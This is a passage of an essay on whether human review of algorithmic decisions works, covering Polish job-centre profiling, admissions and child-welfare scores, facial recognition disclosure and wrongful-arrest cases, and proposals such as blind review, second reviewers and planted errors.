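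The profile was meant as advice, and clerks could refuse it. Early statistics indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch reports that they mostly lacked time to consider the decision in detail, and also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody questioned it later.

A government evaluation found that many people who worked with the system considered it useless in their daily work. AlgorithmWatch reports this as 44 percent of job centers, while GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports it as 44 percent of the staff. They didn't necessarily think the profiles were wrong, since a clerk might also call the software useless because it only confirmed what was already obvious.

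The 1 percent may also understate how much influence clerks had. In many offices the computer effectively decided, but in others the profile was one part of a broader assessment, and clerks sometimes adjusted it to suit the unemployed person. Clerks could also steer the result during the interview, because they had to fit each answer into a list of options, such as the 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who picked a different option to get a different profile would have had nothing to override, and the case would have appeared in the statistics as agreement.

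*How Context Matters*, a study of how Polish caseworkers oversaw the software, argues that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. It attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organization, professionalism and technology. The reasons AlgorithmWatch gives fit this explanation better than they fit automation bias.

The clerk's check was especially important because the profiling law gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's decision or demand human intervention. Some submitted formal complaints anyway. The government stopped using the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law what data the system could use. The court's objection did not concern whether clerks were really making the decisions.

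### Screeners who noticed the errors

Child-welfare hotline workers did better. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and some of them see a risk score for each report. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a fault had made some of the scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval, according to Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

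This is the difference that matters in a reviewer, and the London officers showed much less of it in the first tests. But "less likely" doesn't mean the workers caught most of the errors. Nobody assigned the workers to different conditions, so we can only guess what helped them.

Officials most likely overrule these systems at different rates because they have different information. A hotline worker knows what the caller reported, which may conflict with a wrong score. The London officers had only the two pictures that the software had already compared. Polish clerks talked to the person being profiled, but many had no time to think about whether the profile made sense.

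Authority is a less obvious explanation, since on paper the Polish clerks had more of it. They could refuse a profile themselves, while the hotline workers had to ask a supervisor. How the supervisor reacts may matter more. Asking for approval is a small obstacle if supervisors usually give it, and a worker who gets approval shares the blame if the decision turns out to be wrong.

Experienced officials don't always help the person affected when they overrule a system. An override rate doesn't distinguish decisions that narrow racial disparities from those that widen them. In research by Cheng and others, described by Lee and colleagues, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation from 20 percent under the algorithm alone to 9 percent. In Kentucky, however, Albright found that judges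 departed from bail recommendations in favor of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

### Changing the score

Officials who agree with the software may have followed it, or they may have been going to make the same decision anyway. The best way to find out is to change the output and see whether the decision changes too. Lee and colleagues did this with 19,545 applications from the 2022 admissions cycle at a selective American university.

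The researchers could not ethically give some applicants a score they knew to be worse, so they built two models that predicted admission about equally well but were trained on slightly different past data. Each model rated every applicant from 1 to 10. The scores differed for 73 percent of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was 1.5 points. The researchers then chose at random which score the admissions officers would see.

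Where the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4 percent of applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points is small enough to be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of score had little effect on the decisions.

That is probably right, but less reassuring than it sounds. The data rule out an effect of much more than one percentage point, but only 4 percent of applicants get in, so one point would still raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. Lee and colleagues add that the effect did not grow consistently as the two scores moved further apart, but half of the figures behind this point seem to have the wrong sign, so it deserves less weight.

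The officers also had good reason not to depend on the score. They read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications needed attention, with no cutoff. The experiment can't show whether they ignored the score or used it while allowing for some error. It also can't show whether they would have noticed a faulty score, because both models were reasonable.

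The experiment's question is still very useful for the right to contest, because the SCHUFA ruling depends on whether a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score. If a bank ran a similar test and found that different scores hardly changed its decisions, it would have good evidence that its staff were really deciding. Showing only that applicants with high scores got more loans would not settle the matter. Admission rates at the university also rose steadily with the score, as we would expect if both the software and the officers recognized strong applicants.

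Studies of courts have had mixed results. According to Lee and colleagues, judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, but were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time. In a randomized experiment, showing judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions.

### What a 1 percent override rate can mean

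A reviewer who overrules 1 percent of the software's outputs might be checking carefully or hardly at all, depending on how often the software is wrong. Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 cases, and staff in both overrule the software 100 times. If the software was wrong in 100 cases at the first office and 1,000 at the second, staff at the first may have caught every error, but staff at the second missed at least 900.

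| | Software right 99% of the time | Software right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs that staff overrule | 90 | 90 |
| Right outputs that staff overrule | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of wrong outputs caught | 90% | 9% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 920 |

Staff in the first office catch nearly every error. Staff in the second notice only the most obvious ones and approve the rest. Reviewing the overruled cases wouldn't reveal this difference, because 90 of the 100 overrides in each office were correct.

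The two offices differ in the cases that staff accepted. In the first office, 10 of the 9,900 accepted outputs are wrong, and in the second, 910 are. Someone who properly investigated 100 random accepted cases from each office would expect to find about nine errors in the second and probably none in the first. This is a modest amount of work for an organization that makes thousands of decisions, but whoever does it needs to form a view before seeing what the software and the first reviewer concluded.

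The organization also needs to investigate some overruled cases to find out how many correct outputs its staff reject. In London, the identity checks showed which accepted alerts were wrong, but nobody could tell which rejected alerts were correct. In the last test, however, street officers stopped and arrested one person whose alert staff in the van had rejected, and the match was correct.

An average override rate can also hide differences between periods and reviewers. The 38 percent in London includes a period when officers accepted everything, so it helps to break the rate down by date and by reviewer. Breaking it down by the group that affected people belong to, and by whether the override helped or harmed them, could reveal a pattern like the one in Kentucky. Records of how long each review took are useful mainly when the times are very short. Nobody can weigh the facts of a benefits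 case in two seconds, but a recorded time of ten minutes may only mean that the clerk left the file open while away from the desk.

This assumes that someone can eventually establish the right answer. An identity document can usually do that for a face match, but nothing similar exists for the "right" profile of an unemployed person. An organization can still test whether caseworkers or the software determine the profile. Suppose caseworkers who haven't seen the software's profile choose the same one for 80 people out of 100, while caseworkers who have seen it keep it for 99. The software, rather than the caseworkers, determined the profiles of the other 19 people, although it may have been right about them.

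## Can the person affected bring a challenge, and does it work?

When the reviewing official misses an error, the person affected may be the only one left who knows the result is wrong. To get it corrected, that person has to find out that software was involved, learn why the result went against them, and reach somebody who can change it while a correction still helps. Many people never begin a challenge because nobody tells them about the software.

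### Finding out that software was used

*Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (The Washington Post, 2024) is based on records reporters obtained of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which police in 15 US states had used facial recognition. Police routinely failed to tell the people they arrested that they had used it. Some officers wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", while others credited a witness or another officer. In Evansville, Indiana, police said they had identified a man from his tattooed arms, long hair and old booking photos, although internal records show that a face search had helped them.

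Such wording can mislead a judge as well as the accused. In 2022 a Louisiana detective swore to being "advised by a credible source" to look at Quran Reid, a 28-year-old from Atlanta. The source was facial recognition software. Reid spent six days in jail, accused of buying purses with stolen credit cards in a state he said he had never visited. He only learned about the software from his lawyer, days after his arrest. The case ended after the lawyer pointed out that Reid has a mole on his face and the man in the picture did not.

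Miami's police kept unusually good records. Over four years they ran 2,500 face searches, in cases that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. The Post found that only one in 16 of the people arrested had been told about the technology. The true share may be higher, because reporters could not reach everyone and police said they had sometimes used the software for other purposes, such as finding a known suspect's social media account. But even if the share were three times as high, about four in five would not have been told. After seeing these findings, Miami's police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure, but the prosecutors would not commit to reviewing all 186 cases.

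A face search can put an innocent lookalike into a photo line-up, and a defendant who doesn't know about the search cannot explain to a jury why the witness picked the wrong person. Some departments told the Post that they have no duty to mention a match because they never arrest anyone on a match alone, but the match can still affect the evidence that comes after it.

In Coral Springs, Florida, each face search result comes with the instruction "Please do not document this investigative lead". A senior officer there said the department would disclose the search if asked about it in a criminal case. A defense lawyer has little reason to ask about a search that the police report doesn't mention, and asking may not be enough. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, cites a 2025 Michigan case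 in which a court refused such a request as "too speculative". The United States has no national rule on whether police must disclose a face search.

Prosecutors have a general duty to hand over evidence that favors the accused, under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in Brady v. Maryland. Courts disagree on whether that duty covers face searches. Lesley describes the case of Willie Lynch. Florida police used face search software to identify him as a suspected drug dealer, and the software gave the match only one star for confidence. The police did not disclose this. In 2018 an appeals court rejected Lynch's complaint because he had not shown a reasonable probability that the documents would have changed the outcome of his trial. That is hard to show for a defendant who never had the chance to investigate the search before trial.

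Disclosure is practical. Colorado has required it since 2022, and police in Arvada gave the Post documents showing that they had disclosed every use since then. Defendants who know about a search can also challenge it successfully. In Minnesota, a public defender helped persuade a judge to exclude a match because the software does not "consistently produce accurate results".

People turned down for a job or a loan in Europe may not find out that an algorithm made the decision if the employer or bank wrongly believes that its staff did.

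### What a defendant may see

A defendant who knows about a face search still needs details of the search. The leading American case began with a robbery in West New York, New Jersey, in November 2019. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), a man hit a store employee with a pistol and escaped with $8,950. State analysts found no match for a still from the security footage and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective chose a new still, ran a search and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee then picked him from a set of six photos, as did the store manager, who had not seen the robbery but thought she had seen the robber on an earlier visit to the store.

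Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items. These included

- the name and version of the software, its source code and its error rates,
- the original still and every edited copy,
- the list of candidates, with their ranks and scores,
- details of the photo database, and
- the analyst's notes and qualifications.

Prosecutors supplied the matching photo and the top ten candidates from each search, with their scores. The trial judge refused to order them to disclose the rest, reasoning that the software had only supplied one more photograph and that police had arrested Arteaga because of the witnesses.

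The appeals court reversed that decision in June 2023. It reasoned that if the search had found the wrong man, the photos would have left the witnesses "with no actual perpetrator to choose". Arteaga could also use the information to question how thoroughly police had investigated, or to argue that another candidate was the robber. Prosecutors had told him to subpoena New York for the information, but the court put that burden on them because the New York police had run the search on their behalf. The court did not exclude the witnesses' identifications, so a jury could still have heard them.

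Arteaga won the right to this information but never received it. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors said they could not provide it, largely because the search had taken place in another state. According to the Post, the New York police refused to hand it over and prosecutors reduced the charges. By then, Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He said he had been visiting relatives on the day of the robbery, but a family friend who had seen him there died of COVID-19 before confirming it. Arteaga, who maintains that he is innocent, pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery so that he could go home to his children, and the accuracy of the match was never tested at trial.

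The ruling seems to have helped at least one other defendant, who told Arteaga in a courthouse cell that he was going home because of it. But public defenders told the Monitor in 2024 that prosecutors were still refusing to supply the information and telling them to subpoena it.

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026) has since narrowed the Arteaga ruling. An informant gave police the Instagram account of a man seen near a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Police searched with his profile picture, and one list of results ranked Tybear Miles eighth out of ten. Several acquaintances recognized him in footage from before the shooting, but no witness identified him as the shooter. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to hand over the same 13 items Arteaga had requested.

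In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a fixed checklist. Prosecutors must identify the tools they used, including the software, the database and the operator, and disclose how they used them, including the picture they searched with, any edits and the resulting matches. The court said a fair trial will require at least this basic information in most cases. Prosecutors had argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not mention it at trial, but the court noted that police had chosen to use the search and that Miles could challenge their investigation. If the other side gives good reasons for keeping trade secrets such as source code confidential, a defendant must show a "particularized need" to get them.

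For most defendants this is probably a sensible division. A lawyer can learn more about a particular match from a ranked list and an edited photo than from thousands of lines of code, and Miles's lawyer told the court he did not know how helpful the code would be. But Lesley calls the exception for proprietary information a loophole, and notes that between 2013 and 2018, courts in at least five states withheld information about algorithms to protect trade secrets. In a 2019 case over a stolen pair of socks, New York prosecutors used the same argument to resist disclosing details of a face search. A defendant may also need to see some of the secret material to explain why he needs the rest.

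Disclosure also depends on police keeping records. Miles received four pages of search results, but the New Jersey State Police said it had no record of a request in his case. The public defender's office told the court that the source of the results was unclear. If prosecutors cannot produce what the court ordered, the trial judge will have to choose a remedy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes facial recognition as still largely unregulated in New Jersey, although ID Tech reports that a state legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

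### Getting reasons that a person can use

In Europe, people can ask for reasons even if they haven't been charged with a crime. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that the customer might not be able to pay. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained its assessment well enough. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that ruling declined to act, saying the agency had already told the customer enough. The customer went back to court, and the Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice what the agency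 had to disclose.

The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The agency might meet the standard by telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

This kind of explanation is useful because it directs people to facts they can check. Suppose a credit agency tells someone, "You would have passed without the two unpaid bills on your file." If that person paid the bills, they can send the receipts, which they would not have known to do from reading a formula. However, the explanation may not show whether the rule itself is fair. The agency could accurately explain that a different postcode would have changed the result, and the person could then only argue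 that postcodes shouldn't count.

The court also ruled that a company cannot refuse to give an explanation just because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It has to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. An Austrian provision generally excluded trade secrets from the right of access, but the court ruled that national law cannot exclude them in every case.

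This favors the individual more than the approach in New Jersey, where defendants must explain why they need secrets they have not seen. It can still be slow, since a company can force a person to argue over a phone contract in front of a regulator, and most people would give up. The ruling concerns solely automated decisions, so it does not help people whose case a human really decided, though Article 86 of the AI Act may eventually fill part of this gap.

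### Reaching somebody who will look

A person who is given a clear reason for a decision still needs somebody to reconsider it. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, began delivering food for Uber Eats in 2019. To use the app, he had to take selfies, which software compared with his account picture. In 2021 Uber removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches" between the photos. He asked for a human to review them.

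By Manjang's account, the software failed to recognise him in a one-to-one check, which is a false negative. Nobody notices a missed match in a face search, but Manjang knew about his immediately. His case was also easy to review, since an employee could have compared his photos or asked him for identification on a video call.

Manjang took Uber to an employment tribunal, alleging race discrimination. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which helped fund his case, was concerned that nobody had told him his account was being deactivated and that he had no clear and effective way to challenge the technology. He eventually got his account back, and Uber settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024, before the final hearing.

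Uber said that its checks included robust human review and that automated face verification was not the reason for Manjang's "temporary loss of access". The case was settled, so no tribunal decided whether this was true or whether the software worked less well for Black couriers. It would have been hard for Manjang to tell whether a human had reviewed his photos. If someone had, that person either failed to recognize him or removed him for another reason he did not understand. If nobody had, he had asked for the safeguard that Article 22 provides for solely automated decisions.

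The case took about three years from his removal to the settlement. Few couriers could fight that long without help, and most would probably have found other work. A courier with a locked account loses income every day, so a dispute needs an answer within hours or days. Even the one month that the ICO normally allows for a review is longer than many people could go without pay.

### How many wrong decisions survive

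Some of the best figures on who appeals come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people covered by Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled Americans. They often require patients to get approval before treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research group, insurers decided about 53 million requests for approval in 2024 and denied about 4.1 million of them in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11 to 12 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed about four in five of those appealed.

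Not all of these denials involved an algorithm, and KFF's figures do not separate out those that did. In many cases a doctor or nurse made the decision, or the request lacked a document. The figures still show how rarely people appeal, even when they know about a denial and have a doctor who can help them.

Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because the doctor adds information the insurer didn't have, so the figures also don't mean that four in five denials overall were wrong. An insurer that reverses most of its denials on appeal still has good reason to examine those that were never appealed.

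Suppose an organization makes 1,000 wrong decisions. If people appeal 10 percent of them and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, reviewers correct 80 decisions:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 80

The other 920 stand. The table varies the two rates.

| Wrong decisions appealed | Appeals that succeed | Decisions corrected | Decisions that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 920 |
| 10% | 100% | 100 | 900 |
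| 20% | 80% | 160 | 840 |
| 50% | 80% | 400 | 600 |

The organization would correct only 20 more decisions if its reviewers were perfect, but 80 more if twice as many people appealed to the same reviewers. An organization that reports an 80 percent success rate may therefore have a fair appeals process that leaves almost all of its mistakes uncorrected.

Citron argued that one successful challenge can help many other people. The appeal rate would therefore matter less if the organization looked for a common fault behind the 80 cases it corrected. An organization that treats each appeal as a separate customer complaint will keep making the same mistake.

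### Suing after an arrest

People wrongly arrested by police in the United States can sue for damages. One important case, Osorio v. Kilmer, arose after a man presented a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, on August 30, 2024. The teller refused it, and the man left. According to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, a blog post about the lawsuit (Uniting Now, 2026), Detective Ryan Kilmer then ran a still from the bank's camera through facial recognition software, which returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile.

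Kilmer concluded that the suspect was Osorio, for reasons the lawsuit does not explain. Osorio's lawyers say that he and the man at the bank had little in common beyond being Black and having facial hair, and that Kilmer did nothing else to confirm the match. Police arrested and jailed Osorio. ID Tech reports that prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

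On November 6, 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

On the facts alleged, Kilmer chose between two men, so the software did not make the decision alone. Under European data protection law, his choice might have counted as meaningful human involvement, and Osorio would then have had no right to human intervention. Judge Meredith's test suits face matches better because it depends on whether police had other evidence, not on whether a person had looked at the result.

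Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. He argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation, but the judge declined to grant immunity at this stage. Under Florence's own policy, a match was already only a lead, and under a template policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), facial recognition likewise does not by itself establish probable cause. These policies may help Osorio argue that a careful officer would have known that a match alone did not justify an arrest. But the template was revised in May 2025, after his arrest, and an officer can break department policy without violating the Constitution.

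When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case this early, the judge must assume that the complaint's factual claims are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may be able to show that he had other evidence, in which case the ruling on uncorroborated matches would not settle the case. He can also raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence. No court has decided whether he must pay anything. Other judges do not have to follow a ruling by a federal trial judge.

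The ruling also leaves open how much corroboration is enough. Porcha Woodruff lost her lawsuit in Detroit, where police had followed the match with a photo line-up. The ACLU had urged the court to find that the faulty match tainted the investigation and that police lacked probable cause, according to its case summary, *Woodruff v. Oliver*. If other courts follow both decisions, a detective who shows a lookalike's photo to a witness will be much safer from a lawsuit than one who doesn't, even though the witness's choice may add very little evidence.

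Many of these suits depend on what the officer left out of the warrant request. The court asks whether a judge would still have approved the warrant with the missing facts included. In Robert Dillon's case, the ACLU alleges that the officer knew a search of license plate records had indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the time of the crime. According to the complaint, the officer left this out, along with the poor quality of the image and physical features that set Dillon apart from the suspect. If that is right, the judge approved the warrant without seeing evidence against the match that police already had.

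Courts can also exclude evidence that police obtained with a misleading search request. ACLU of Ohio describes a murder case in which Cleveland police applied to search the home of a suspect named Tolbert without telling the judge that they were relying on facial recognition. The trial judge threw out the evidence they found there, and prosecutors appealed. This remedy gives police a reason to be honest with judges, but it does little for an innocent person whose home is searched, because a search that finds nothing leaves no evidence to exclude.

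A lawsuit can compensate someone for lost wages and legal costs, and it can make other departments more careful, but it comes too late to prevent the arrest. Robert Williams settled with Detroit more than four years after police handcuffed him in front of his daughters, and money cannot undo the 163 days Angela Lipps spent in custody. In both cases, and in Osorio's, a detective might have prevented the arrest by first asking where the person had been.

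The threat of a lawsuit also works only if the person keeps contesting the charges long enough to sue. Lesley recounts that Nijeer Parks, whom New Jersey police arrested after a false match, spent ten days in jail and waited almost a year for prosecutors to drop the case. Parks considered a plea deal although he was innocent. A plea deal would have given him a conviction, and American courts generally do not award damages for a wrongful prosecution unless the conviction is overturned first.

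## What would make human review effective?

Damages come after the harm, so most reformers want somebody to catch the error earlier. In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, collected many of the proposals. It starts with four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. A reviewer needs a way to override the system, enough information to judge its output, the freedom to disagree with it, and "fitting intentions", which means actually wanting to protect the people affected. The organization then has to provide

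- fair working conditions and enough time for each case,
- training that covers the system's typical failures,
- reviewers with expert knowledge where the subject requires it,
- outputs that reviewers can understand, on a screen that encourages them to think,
- assurance that nobody will punish them for overruling the system or blame them for faults in its design,
- a second reviewer and attention tests where errors are rare but serious,
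- outside audits and checks on samples of finished cases, and
- a way for affected people to report mistakes.

Few people would object to any item on this list, but the evidence is much better for some than for others. The list also includes little about looking for evidence outside the system, which would have helped Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff most.

### Evidence from outside the picture

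Detroit accepted strict rules on such evidence when it settled with Williams. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) bars police from arresting anyone, or requesting an arrest warrant, based only on a face match and a line-up. Police also need "additional independent reliable evidence", such as DNA or phone location data, and two commanders must approve the arrest or the request in writing. Other terms address mistakes that police in Detroit and elsewhere had made.

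| Detroit's rule | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|
| The search report lists any other photos of the same person in the database, with their dates | Michigan's lists left out Williams's current license photo, and nobody seems to have noticed |
| Detectives attach the search report to every warrant request | The request for Williams's arrest did not mention that the matching photo came from an expired license |
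| Only a witness who saw the suspect in person can view a line-up | The Shinola contractor had only watched the footage |
| Police need independent evidence before they hold a photo line-up | A face search put Woodruff's photo in front of the victim |
| An officer who does not know who the suspect is shows the photos one at a time | An officer in Missouri steered a witness toward Christopher Gatlin |

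A weaker rule would only bar police from relying on a match alone. The California Senate Judiciary Committee considered a bill with this rule, which also required officers to examine results carefully and consider that they might be wrong. Such a rule probably wouldn't have prevented Woodruff's arrest, because the victim had also picked her photo from a line-up. Detroit's rule would have prevented it. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this kind of line-up "rigged".

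Detroit's rules have a gap, though. Police may not put a photo from the face search into a line-up, but the ACLU describes this as a ban on that particular photo. A different photo of the same lookalike would mislead a witness just as much, so the protection comes mainly from requiring other evidence first, and that evidence has to be good. The form where detectives record it has boxes for DNA, fingerprints and witness statements, but a witness who only thinks the suspect looks familiar adds very little.

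Many American departments already had rules that their officers ignored. Detroit's are harder to ignore because a federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and the city may not weaken these protections before then. The department also treats any violation of its facial recognition policy as major misconduct, for which an officer can be fired.

The local news outlet BridgeDetroit reports that Detroit police ran nine face searches in 2025, 91 percent fewer than in 2023. That implies about 100 searches in 2023, which fits the department's own counts. The table combines BridgeDetroit's total for 2024 with figures from the late June edition of the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2023) and from editions published in October 2023, April 2024 and December 2025.

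| Period | Searches | Searches per week |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 to June 25, 2023 | 69 | 2.7 |
| June 26 to October 15, 2023 | 23 | 1.4 |
| January 1 to April 21, 2024 | 14 | 0.9 |
| April 22 to December 31, 2024 | 14 | 0.4 |
| January 1 to December 28, 2025 | 9 | 0.2 |

The department credits policy changes it made under the settlement in August 2024, but the weekly rate had already fallen by about two-thirds before the settlement. A likelier cause of that early fall is a rule that James White, then police chief, announced in August 2023, after Woodruff's case became public. According to Newsday, White required evidence, beyond the technology, that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime". Williams's lawsuit was still under way then and may also have influenced White.

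With fewer searches, fewer innocent people end up on a candidate list. The drop in searches doesn't show whether analysts have become better at rejecting wrong faces. One of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, compared with 37 of 92 in the first nine and a half months of 2023, but with so few searches, chance alone would produce a result that low about 7 percent of the time. We also can't tell how many crimes went unsolved because the department ran fewer searches, since it told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest.

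New Jersey may write this kind of limit into state law. A legislative committee has advanced a bill on the use of face matches in arrest warrants, a subject that *License Plate Tracking and Police AI* (Migueis, 2026) also covers. Two other bills are more modest. *Assembly, No. 759* (New Jersey Legislature, 2026) would have the attorney general study how police use facial recognition and recommend a statewide policy. A-3076 calls for a similar study of AI and a policy requiring officers to check AI-written police reports for accuracy, as *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) reports. That check could easily become a formality, like the other reviews that depend on someone noticing a rare mistake in a plausible document.

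### Judging before seeing the verdict

Another remedy is to hide the software's output until the reviewer has recorded an answer. The EDPS notes that some AI-assisted radiology already works this way, and it suggests the method for tasks that are not urgent. None of the laws on automated decisions described so far requires it.

Experiments support the idea mainly when the first answer still counts in the final result. An organization could ensure this by locking the first answer and sending every disagreement to someone else.

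Locking in reviewers' answers before they see the algorithm's recommendation would also help auditors. An outside audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. If officers had recorded their own assessments first, auditors could compare them with the recommendations to see how often the officers actually agreed.

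The verdict is harder to hide in a face search, because the software chose every face on the candidate list. Police can still hide the scores and the ranking. For a live alert, they could also show the officer the passer-by's picture next to several similar faces from the watchlist, without revealing which one set off the alert. If the officer picks a different face or none, that is a good reason to doubt the match. But this takes time, and in London people the cameras flagged sometimes reached the street officers within seconds.

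### Adding a second reviewer

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires at least two people to check a match made by a high-risk system that identifies people at a distance, including by their faces. Whoever uses the system may not act on the match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This would apply to a venue that uses cameras to search for banned visitors, if that use is legal at all.

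EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate. An urgent search for a kidnapper might justify that. But wrong matches do some of their worst harm when these authorities act on them, so a general waiver would remove the check where people need it most. The EU has also postponed the rule, along with other requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027.

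How much the rule achieves will depend on how "separately" is interpreted. The EDPS describes two ways to organize a second check. In a sequential review, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. In a parallel review, both judge the case without knowing each other's answer.

Suppose 1,000 wrong matches reach a reviewer who accepts 200 of them. The table shows how many of those 200 a second reviewer would also accept.

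| Second reviewer | Wrong matches that both accept |
|---|---|
| Sees the first reviewer's approval and agrees 80% of the time | 160 |
| Judges separately, but half of the same faces are misleading | 100 |
| Judges separately and makes unrelated mistakes | 40 |

A second reviewer's approval of a match is useful only if that reviewer might have refused it. A reviewer who approves almost everything a colleague has approved would usually have approved the match whether it was right or wrong. The case file still shows two signatures, so anyone who reads it later will probably trust the match more than they should.

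Real cases are consistent with this. An analyst, a manager and the investigator all approved Woodruff's match. In Romford, street officers never rejected a match that their colleagues in the van had accepted.

Detroit's settlement relies partly on this weaker design. The examiner who finds a lead must "corroborate" it with another examiner and a supervisor, and all three sign. But all three look at the same faces, so their agreement isn't independent corroboration. The department could improve the check with little extra work by giving the second examiner the full candidate list without revealing the first examiner's choice, and dropping the lead unless both pick the same person.

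Parallel review also misses more true matches. If two reviewers each accept 90 percent of the true matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 81 percent of them. Police would have to decide whether the protection is worth losing those leads.

Sequential review makes more sense when the second reviewer is checking something different from the first. Detroit's two commanders must decide whether there is enough other evidence for an arrest, and they can do that well after seeing the examiners' conclusion.

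### Making reviewers stop and think

Some designers try to interrupt a reviewer who is about to accept an output. The EDPS recommends "awareness checkpoints", such as a short question about the case or a simulated fault the reviewer must handle. It warns that even screen colors can encourage reviewers to accept a result too quickly, and that too much information overloads them.

A reminder on its own probably does little. When Skitka displayed the word "verify" to students in a flight simulator, they made about as many errors as before. A useful prompt should be impossible to answer without looking at the evidence. Detroit's forms do this fairly well. The examiner must enter how many other photos of the suspect are in the database, and the detective must record which further investigation established the grounds for an arrest. A detective who has done no such investigation can't complete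 the form truthfully.

A benefits office could ask reviewers to give one relevant fact that the software did not use. It should ask for this both when they accept the output and when they reject it, because asking only when they reject it would make disagreeing more work than agreeing.

Explaining the output to the reviewer can improve decisions, but it can also make them worse. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with a machine's recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse treatments. A simple explanation can make a wrong answer sound sensible. Other research the EDPS cites found that simple explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and people had a reason to get it right, so the effect of an explanation seems to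 depend a good deal on the design.

### Planting errors

Airport security staff examine X-ray images for weapons that almost never appear. To keep staff alert, a technology called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable times and immediately shows staff whether they caught each one.

The same method could be useful for live facial recognition. In London, officers confirmed only 17 of 2,878 alerts in 2026 as false. If the police added one planted false alert for every 20 the system produced, officers would see about 144 more wrong matches, raising the share of wrong alerts from 0.6 percent to about 5 percent. An officer who approved every alert would soon learn that they had approved false ones.

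The EDPS recommends the technique but gives no figures for how much it improves detection. It also cites research suggesting that people show less automation bias if they experience the system's failures during training.

Because the organization knows the right answers for planted errors, it can also use them to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, which an override rate can't show. If a reviewer rejects 80 of 100 planted errors, the reviewer's true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 70 and 90 percent. The test also has to include matches known to be correct, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The planted errors need to be realistic lookalikes, because a company that planted only obvious mismatches could report excellent results without learning whether its reviewers catch harder ones.

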